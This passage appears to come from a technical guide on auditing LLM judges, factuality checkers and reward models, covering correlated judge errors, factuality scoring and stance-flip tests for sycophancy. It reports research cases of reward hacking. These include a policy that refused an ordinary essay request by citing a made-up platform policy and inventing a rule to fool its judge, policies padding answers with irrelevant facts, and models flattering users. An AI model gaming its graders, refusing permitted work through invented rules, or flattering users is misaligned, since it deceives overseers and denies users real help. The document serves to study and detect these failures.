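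Gozel concludes that the check predicts where commit-first judging is safe, but three attempts are too few to rely on. Opus solved interval merging only once in three attempts, yet the method then worked in both runs. If the judge really had a one-in-three chance of a correct solution, two successes would happen only 11% of the time, so either the runs were lucky or the estimate was too low. Even three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

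To show that a judge succeeds at least 90% of the time, an auditor needs 29 successes in a row, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$. At the prices above, 29 attempts would cost about 36 pence with Opus. If the judge will grade many different questions, the 29 should be a random sample of them, preferably of those the policy gets wrong, and each needs a trusted answer. An auditor with trusted answers to every question could grade with them directly, so the check is most useful when only a small sample of a large set has them.

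### Checking long answers claim by claim

An essay has no final answer to match. The usual approach is to break it into parts that a search can check.

1. A language model splits the response into claims, each with one fact, and rewrites them to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
2. It drops opinions and anything else that nobody could verify.
3. A search engine looks for evidence on each claim.
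4. A model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. The response's score is its factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total.

Splitting responses into claims seems reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims taken from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and another 13 needed context to make sense.

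Verification is much weaker. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often different checkers accept a claim whose correct label is "unsupported". The labelled claims came from two sets, VeriFastScore, which shares its name with one of the checkers, and FaStFact-Bench, which was labelled by people.

| Checker | Searches per response | Unsupported claims accepted, VeriFastScore set | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
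|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without search | 0 | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55.5% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

Even the best checker accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. More searching did not guarantee better results, since SAFE made the most searches and did worse on the human-labelled set than Opus did without searching. EAVer groups related claims and reuses the evidence, so it needs only about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore and has similar error rates.

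A checker that misses 36% of false claims will still flag most careless responses. If its errors are independent, it misses all three false claims in a response about 5% of the time, but it misses a single false claim among many true ones 36% of the time. A policy trained on the checker's verdicts can also learn which kinds of false claim go undetected.

Technical reports are harder to check because the evidence is often spread over whole papers. Huang and colleagues tested four checkers that rely on short search extracts, and their accuracy was between 52.5% and 58.5%. The published figures imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have been more accurate than all four. The checkers made more mistakes on supported claims than on unsupported ones because they tend to answer "unsupported" when the search finds nothing. SAFE, for example,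 rejected 59% of supported claims but accepted about 20% of unsupported ones.

Huang and colleagues' own checker reads full documents and asks follow-up questions about them. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version rejected 12% of supported claims and, by the same calculation, accepted roughly a quarter of unsupported ones. It cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of five cut that to $0.30 but lowered accuracy to 77.9%. Checking 300 responses with four claims each would cost about $1,400 one claim at a time or $360 in groups, and would take three human raters about 143 hours.

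### When the factuality score becomes the target

Factual precision measures whether claims are true but not whether they answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a policy can exploit this. When they asked an early version of their policy who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with several rewards and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of the starting model.

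| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per response | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward with the highest precision produced the responses that GPT-4o rated lowest. Adding a relevance term fixed this, but that term comes from an ordinary judge that compares the response with a reference model's, so it brings back some of the weakness that checking claims was meant to avoid.

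In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five factuality methods, including this one, on the same starting model. They found no significant improvement over that model, except in two cases on long answers. They ran only about a tenth of the published training for this method, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. Another method, built for short questions, reduced long answers to one word. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that answered at length.

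A stricter reward may be harder to exploit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response one point if retrieved documents contradicted nothing in it and zero otherwise, so true filler couldn't make up for a false claim. Training with this reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, and the policy's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by only 1.4%. Using VeriScore's precision as the reward instead lowered that score by 22.8%.

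A checker that only looks for contradictions can miss invented facts. No document is likely to contradict a claim about a census that never took place, so the claim passes. A checker that requires supporting evidence would reject it, but would also reject true claims when its search finds no support. Requiring support is safer for names, dates and sources that ought to be easy to find. Catching invented citations also requires a separate check that the source exists.

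### Repeated samples and repeated falsehoods

Consistency-based detection needs neither a reference nor a search. The auditor asks the policy the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. A common measure is semantic entropy, which groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If ten answers to the bone question split five, three and two between different numbers, $H$ is 1.03. If all ten say 206, $H$ is zero. It is also zero if all ten say 212, so the measure can't tell a fact the policy knows from a falsehood it always repeats.

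In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on two sets of factual questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples and the model's default answer all agreed in meaning. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy measures how much the samples vary in meaning, and self-consistent errors don't vary.

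More worryingly, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while errors that varied became much rarer. Detectors trained on the model's internal activations detected self-consistent errors better than semantic entropy did, but still did worse on them than on varying errors.

A second model can help because models tend to repeat different falsehoods. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) therefore proposes measuring agreement over samples from several models. The auditor should have the second model answer the question itself rather than judge the first model's answer. In Zhou's experiment, judges from other families accepted many of the trained policy's wrong answers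 when shown them, but a judge that solved the questions itself almost never reached the same wrong answer.

Agreement becomes even less informative when it is also the training reward. Some methods take the policy's most common answer as correct and reward every sample that matches it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the policy towards always giving its most likely answer, even if it is wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) observed this when training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. Agreement rose much faster than under training with correct answers, but accuracy did not improve with it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that only models with extra mathematical training gained from this kind of reward. A general model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after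 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

Suppose a policy outputs 212 in six samples out of ten and 206 in the other four. Its entropy is 0.67, which would prompt an auditor to look. If training rewards the majority answer until the policy always outputs 212, the entropy falls to zero and the warning disappears. An auditor who relies on consistency should therefore sample the starting policy too, and check any question on which the answers varied before training but now agree.

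## Adding stronger judges or a panel of judges

Many questions have no trusted answer to check against, so developers often respond to a doubtful score by adding a stronger judge or a panel of judges. Another judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three judges each accept 40% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the panel passes $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, of wrong answers. If all three accept the same wrong answers, it passes 40%, the same as a single judge. A majority vote would pass 35.2% of wrong answers even if the judges' errors were independent. Requiring unanimity catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. If each judge independently rejects 10% of right answers, the panel rejects 27%.

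Real judges fall in between. Suppose half of the wrong answers are persuasive, and each judge accepts 70% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the others. Each judge still accepts 40% overall, but a panel that must be unanimous now passes 17.2%, nearly all of them persuasive. If training then teaches the policy to make only persuasive mistakes, the panel's pass rate doubles to 34.3%, although no judge has changed. As Zhou points out, independence is the best case for such a panel, and any further tendency to make the same mistakes raises the share of wrong answers it accepts.

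The errors of any two judges in this example have a correlation of 0.375. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured almost the same average, 0.391, among nine judges from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ among $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

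$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

By this measure, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items are ambiguous, so the human majority may not always be right, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

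Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models from their own provider most, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Using a different provider is therefore a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee different errors. Even a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized "decision models" and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

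A panel's effective number of votes can also make the panel look safer than it is, because the number is calculated only from correlations between pairs of judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

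It is tempting to treat disagreement among judges as a measure of how doubtful a score is. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it misses the part that matters most. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$ gives a response the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $c$ is an error all judges share and $u_j$ is the judge's own error. If the errors are independent of one another, averaging $J$ judges leaves an error with variance $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)/J$. More judges shrink the second term but not the first, and their disagreement depends only on $u_j$. Three scores of 8, 8 and 9 fit a response worth about 8 equally well as one worth 5 that all three judges overrate by 3. Adding any amount to $q$ and subtracting it from $c$ leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation on the scores alone can separate the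 two.

Their test on real judges found a modest benefit from averaging. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 arithmetic test questions, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the questions. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer on 10.0% of questions, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, which was selected using other questions. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

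### How much a stronger judge helps

A stronger judge can slow reward hacking considerably. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school arithmetic. The judges saw the worked solution but no reference answer, and gave a one-word verdict. Wang set each threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

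| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges resisted exploits better, but even the best ended up accepting almost half of the wrong answers. Across families, size predicted resistance poorly. These judges are small and could not reason before answering, so current judges would probably do better.

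Wang also showed the successful exploits to a Llama judge that had played no part in those runs. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge barely raised the Llama judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted). Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges raised it by 7% to 36% of the gap between its usual level and 100%. This suggests that a second judge adds less protection when the first is strong, because exploits that fool a strong judge are more likely to fool other judges too.

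Training on a panel's scores doesn't prevent hacking either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four models from different families, including the policy itself. Accuracy on arithmetic improved at first, then fell while the panel's score kept rising. Showing the judge the correct answer in only 1% of evaluations helped more than adding three judges, and largely prevented the problem in the paper's main set-up, where the policy judges itself.

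### Reasoning judges as training rewards

Judges that reason before giving a score usually do better on standard tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether their scores also make better training rewards. The researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score, while the main reasoning judges also learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies on the smaller judges' scores and had the gold judge assess the results.

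| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge (maximum 100) | Policies' gold score by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |

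All five judges agreed with the gold judge about equally well on ordinary responses, but this agreement did not predict what happened in training. With the first three, the policies earned high scores from the training judge and low ones from the gold judge. With the last two, the gold judge's scores rose as well, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

Those high scores did not reflect quality. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the model trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that platform policy forbade essays. It then inserted a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. The researchers read about 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to warn against it, but this did not work.

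The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no role in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39%. A policy trained on a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. One of its methods was to add invented requirements to the user's request and then meet them in its response. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this experiment doesn't show whether the trick would work on another company's judge.

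The researchers conclude that an effective reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning. That access may also be why the gold judge missed an exploit that a person would have noticed at once after reading a few of the essays. A small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably learns to make some of the same mistakes, and a policy can then find them without ever being scored by the gold judge.

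### Rubrics and a panel from three companies

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of judges only for evaluation, not for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. During training, a single judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. This judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

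Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judge with the panel to measure what they call verifier failure, where the training judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

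In 36% of these errors, the training judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the required one. The stronger judge made only about a seventh as many of these errors, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

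Panel checks take three model calls per response at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs less compute, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the gap is how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In each run, its movement correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's. The gap can help decide when to stop training, but it can't identify individual exploits.

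The second source of divergence is rubric design, where the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. The panel measured this by comparing responses from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, and the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

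About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for what they included, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A policy can earn most of that weight by adding material, whether or not all of it is true. A stronger judge would apply the same rubric more accurately but still reward this behavior. The auditor should also ask for a comparison without the rubric, or add criteria that penalize false claims.

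### What a panel can establish

A panel of judges treated as ground truth can show that a policy is exploiting its training judge. If the training judge's scores rise while those of three judges outside the training run do not, the gains probably come from errors peculiar to the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues confirmed this in medicine with HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score was still improving at the end of training with the stronger judge.

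Agreement between the training judge and the panel establishes much less, because an exploit that fools both leaves no gap between them. The panel's members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another, but their F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100 still leave many errors that the judges could share. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only when all three members reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if those unanimous rejections are correct. They state that the panel is not ground truth, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) says the same of the stronger judge from another model family that it uses in this role.

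To find errors that the training judge and the panel share, an auditor should have people label a random sample of the responses that both accepted.

### Letting one model audit another's reasoning

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried a sequential approach, in which a second model reads the first judge's reasoning and verdict and then gives the final verdict. The first judge, Qwen2.5-72B, answered multiple-choice questions with one of four misleading cues in the prompt: a majority opinion, an expert endorsement, an irrelevant remark or the user's own view. Without the second model's audit, it was right 77.6% of the time. The table averages the results over the four cues.

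| Second model | Accuracy answering alone | Accuracy as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |

Three of the five auditors made the results worse. Kimi-K2.5 was the best model when judging alone but the worst auditor. On questions with a majority-opinion cue, it was 40% accurate as an auditor, while copying the first judge's answers would have given 83%, so it must have overturned many correct answers or often failed to give a usable verdict.

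Wang, Lou and colleagues choose the auditor according to the type of cue, using half of the questions to select it and the other half to test it. This raised accuracy from 80.5% without an audit to 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o was always the auditor. The improvement over GPT-4o came entirely from the user-opinion cue, where GLM-5 replaced it as auditor. The method requires knowing in advance which cue is present, and the study audited only one first judge. The researchers also inserted the cues themselves, so the study did not test exploits that a policy had learned.

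The simpler approach of having Kimi-K2.5 answer alone did about as well, averaging 88.6% on the full set of questions. On a separate test based on human preferences between two responses, where guessing would score 50%, the best audit reached 53.0% with GPT-4o, which scored 58.5% alone. If the second model is good enough to answer the question itself, it may be better to use its verdict and never show it the first judge's reasoning.

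### Choosing a second judge

General reputation is a poor basis for choosing a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such judges, cites accuracies from 56% to 85% among 18 judges on difficult rubric items, where guessing would give 50%. The auditor should test candidates on answers already known to be wrong, including some written by the trained policy. If the current judge accepts 40 out of 100 of these answers, for example, the auditor should count how many of those 40 each candidate also accepts.

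| Candidate | Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | Of the 40 the current judge accepted | Wrong answers that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| B | 40 | 16 | 16 |

Candidate A is more accurate on wrong answers, but B is the better second judge because it catches 24 of the current judge's 40 mistakes, while A catches only 12. B repeats the other 16 mistakes, a rate of 40%, but with only 40 cases its true repeat rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The auditor should also run the test on right answers, since a judge that rejects everything would repeat none of these mistakes.

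A judge with a search tool, code execution, or a reference answer is usually better than another model that sees only the same text. It can correct an error that every model learned in training, if it uses the evidence these provide. It should also commit to its own answer before grading.

Finally, the second judge's scores must not be used to train the policy, and neither its scores nor its reasoning should be used to train the judge that provides the reward. Choosing checkpoints by the second judge's score is also a form of optimization. The highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints may be the one that exploits that judge most, so the auditor needs human labels or another judge, not used in training or selection, to assess it.

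## Catching sycophantic agreement by changing the user's stated view

Human raters and model judges usually grade one response at a time, which seldom shows whether the policy was flattering the user. Suppose someone who leans towards leasing a car asks whether leasing is a good idea, and the policy replies that it is sensible because the monthly payments are lower. That may be an honest assessment, but it is flattery if the policy would have told someone who leans towards buying that leasing wastes money. The response reads the same in both cases, so the auditor has to find out what the policy tells a user who leans towards buying.

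A reference answer exposes sycophancy about facts, as in the bone example, but questions of advice and opinion have no reference answer. Comparing judge scores with human scores caught 67.1% of sycophantic cases in Akter and colleagues' test. This comparison depends on human raters, who may also have seen only one side.

### Asking the same question as different users

A stance-flip test supplies the missing comparison.

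1. Ask the question neutrally many times and record which side each answer takes.
2. In new conversations, ask it again with the user stating one view, then with the user stating the opposite view. Give no argument or evidence for either.
3. Compare how often the policy takes each side under the three conditions.

Suppose a policy calls leasing a good idea in 90% of answers to users who state no view, 92% of answers to users who favour it and 50% of answers to users who oppose it. The 40-point drop between the first group and the last is the sign of sycophancy. Testing both views matters because some models lean against the user, which could look like independence in a test of only one view.

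In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on 17 models and 600 everyday advice topics. On each topic, they asked each model 30 times whether something was good or bad, and kept the topic if at least 80% of the answers took the same side. They then collected 30 more answers in new conversations where the user stated the opposite preference, with phrases such as "I prefer" or "I am considering".

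The share of answers that switched to the user's side ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B. None of the eight closed models exceeded 17.5%, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, both from 2026. Most of the nine open models were older and smaller, and only two of the nine stayed within 17.5%. Models switched most on education (39%) and least on the environment (7%).

Two features of the design could inflate these rates. A topic could pass the filter with six of its 30 neutral answers on the minority side, so some answers would have "switched" even if the user had said nothing. These could be much of the total for a model with a rate near 5%, so an auditor should subtract the neutral minority rate. Jiang and colleagues also argue that, because the user adds no relevant information, a switch can only reflect sycophancy, but a user's preference can be relevant to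 personal advice. For example, whether a job in sales is a good idea depends partly on whether the person would like it.

### Changing the user's view in front of the judge

A policy can learn to flatter users only if the judge rewards flattery, so the auditor should run the same test on the judge. The judge sees a question and two fixed responses, one right and one wrong, and picks the one it considers better. The auditor changes only the sentence in the question that states the user's view. The auditor should also show each pair in both orders, since many judges favour the first or second position, and run some pairs twice without changes to measure ordinary variation.

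The table gives invented counts for 200 such pairs. When the user stated no view, the judge picked the right response in 160 pairs and the wrong one in 40.

| User's stated view | Right choices among the 160 | Right choices among the 40 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, second run | 152 | 4 | 156 (78%) |
| Favours the right response | 158 | 22 | 180 (90%) |
| Favours the wrong response | 112 | 2 | 114 (57%) |

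When the user favoured the wrong response, the judge changed 48 of its 160 correct choices (30%). It changed only 8 (5%) on a second run without the user's view, so that view accounts for about 25 points. Overall accuracy falls much less: if half the users are right and half are wrong, the judge is right 73.5% of the time, 6.5 points below its neutral accuracy. A policy trained on its verdicts would still learn that the judge often rewards agreeing with a mistaken user.

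Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, ran a test close to this one on six models. In one of their three tasks, the model chose the better of two fixed answers, A and B, after a nudge such as "It's certainly A" or "It's certainly not A". Their score compares how often it chose A in the two cases:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(A \mid \text{nudge towards } A) + \tau}{P(A \mid \text{nudge away from } A) + \tau}$$

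The constant $\tau$, one in a million, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudge had no effect, 1 means the model chose A ten times as often when nudged towards it, and a negative score means the model went against the nudge. On this task the average scores ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 (a ratio of about 1.8) to 1.35 for Mistral Large 3 (a ratio of about 22). All six models moved more on this task than when they judged moral disputes. The task had no known right answers, so the results show that the judges moved but not how often they moved to the worse response.

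Auditors who use this score should also report the two percentages behind it, because a few percentages of zero can dominate an average score. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, which implies that it chose A about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. If it had chosen A once in the 500 questions with the opposite nudge, the score would have been about 2.7.

The position of the nudge also matters. Bhalla and Gligorić put it just before the instruction to answer. Commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest effect, but a judge could reasonably read such a line as guidance from whoever is running the evaluation. In training, the view would normally be part of the user's original question, so the test should put it there.

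Telling a model not to be sycophantic does not reliably work, and on yes-or-no debate questions it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić got better results with ten worked examples that prompted the model to consider how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. These examples brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned further against the user. Some of the benefit may come from having more space to reason, because the models otherwise had to answer in a single token.

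A simpler fix is to remove the user's view from the judge's copy of the question whenever the answer shouldn't depend on it. Scoring the same response with and without the user's view also shows how much of its score came from agreement.

### Reward models that give in to a suggestion

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five trained reward models fail the same test. The researchers had each model score the possible answers to multiple-choice questions and kept the questions where the right answer scored highest. They then added a line in which the user suggested an answer. The table shows how often the models favored the suggested answer.

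| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

A reward model that relied on its own knowledge would follow 0% of the wrong suggestions (first column) and 100% of the right ones (second column). DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, followed the user about 60% of the time whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so its own knowledge made almost no difference. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this problem. Skywork-Llama-8B led the public leaderboard for reward models at the time but still followed nearly a third of the wrong suggestions.

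Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias from inside the models. A reward model turns each conversation into a long list of numbers, $h$, before computing its score. They averaged these lists over answers that agreed with the user, subtracted the average over answers that disagreed, and scaled the result to get a direction $p$ of length one. Then they removed that direction from every new conversation:

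$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The same method worked well against some simpler biases, such as the one against hedged answers, but the results for sycophancy were mixed. The sycophancy rate fell in 17 of 20 combinations of model and question set, most clearly for Skywork-Qwen-8B on a varied set of reasoning tasks, where it fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But for AllenAI-Llama-8B on arithmetic, it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

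The repair also made the models worse at accepting good corrections. In 18 of the 20 combinations, a reward model that had originally chosen a wrong answer became less likely to accept the right one when the user suggested it. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions less often on general-knowledge questions (36.2%, down from 50.0%), but its acceptance of right suggestions fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models represent agreement with the user and useful information along the same direction. An auditor who tests a repaired judge only with wrong suggestions would miss this decline.

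### Detecting sycophancy from one response

The stance-flip test needs many extra responses, so a detector that works from a single response would save a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues trained several such detectors on their labelled answers. They used AUROC, where guessing scores 50%, to measure how well each detector separated answers that switched from those that stayed the same.

The best detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model, averaged 70.1% over five model families. It reached 88.1% on Mistral's answers but only 59.7% on Gemini's, and every detector performed close to chance on GPT-5.6 Luna. Two small language models, asked directly whether an answer was sycophantic, averaged 59.0% and 53.6%. Jiang and colleagues had told the tested models not to mention the user or the user's preference, which removed obvious clues such as "You're right". Detection might be easier on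 ordinary responses, though honest answers contain that phrase too.

Detectors also transferred poorly between model families. A smaller RoBERTa detector averaged 66.7% on the family it was trained on and 59.5% on the others. The best method scored higher, at 79.5%, when trained on all nine open models and tested on GPT models, but that test was set up differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

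Researchers have reported much higher accuracy for detectors that use a model's internal activations. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write a neutral response to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They broke the model's activations into thousands of features and kept those that grew steadily from one rewrite to the next. A simple classifier on these features sorted responses into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, and did at least as well on three new sets of topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, scored 60.0% to 63.9%.

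The comparison probably exaggerates the classifier's advantage, because the classifier only had to separate the neutral responses from the most extreme rewrites, which the model had produced on request. The "neutral" labels are also doubtful. On a scale from −10 for extreme rejection to +10 for extreme sycophancy, another Gemini model gave the neutral responses an average of 6.0. A judge that called all of them sycophantic and got everything else right would have an accuracy of 67%, so many of Gemini's "errors" may be reasonable readings of the text. The study did not test whether the features detect a policy that quietly changes its answer to suit the user. Until that is shown, these detectors are better suited to choosing responses for a stance-flip test than to replacing it.

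### How preference training amplifies agreement

A judge's bias towards agreement doesn't affect every question equally. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will make a policy more sycophantic. Take a question in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. Under the ideal solution to the standard training objective, that share changes by

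$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing responses, $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting ones, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is again the strength of the drift penalty. Agreement grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

The starting model's uncertainty determines how much a biased reward can increase sycophancy. Suppose agreeing responses score one point higher than correcting ones and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5. If the starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time, training raises that to 65%. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward raises it to 7%. Sycophancy should therefore grow fastest on questions where the starting model was uncertain, so they deserve the most attention in an audit.

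Average scores can wrongly predict the effect of strong optimization. Suppose every correcting response scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing responses then average −0.6, which suggests that training will reduce agreement. It does under weak optimization ($\beta = 10$). With $\beta = 1$, however, $m_1$ is 2.3 and $m_0$ is 1, so the few high-scoring agreeing responses are enough to increase agreement.

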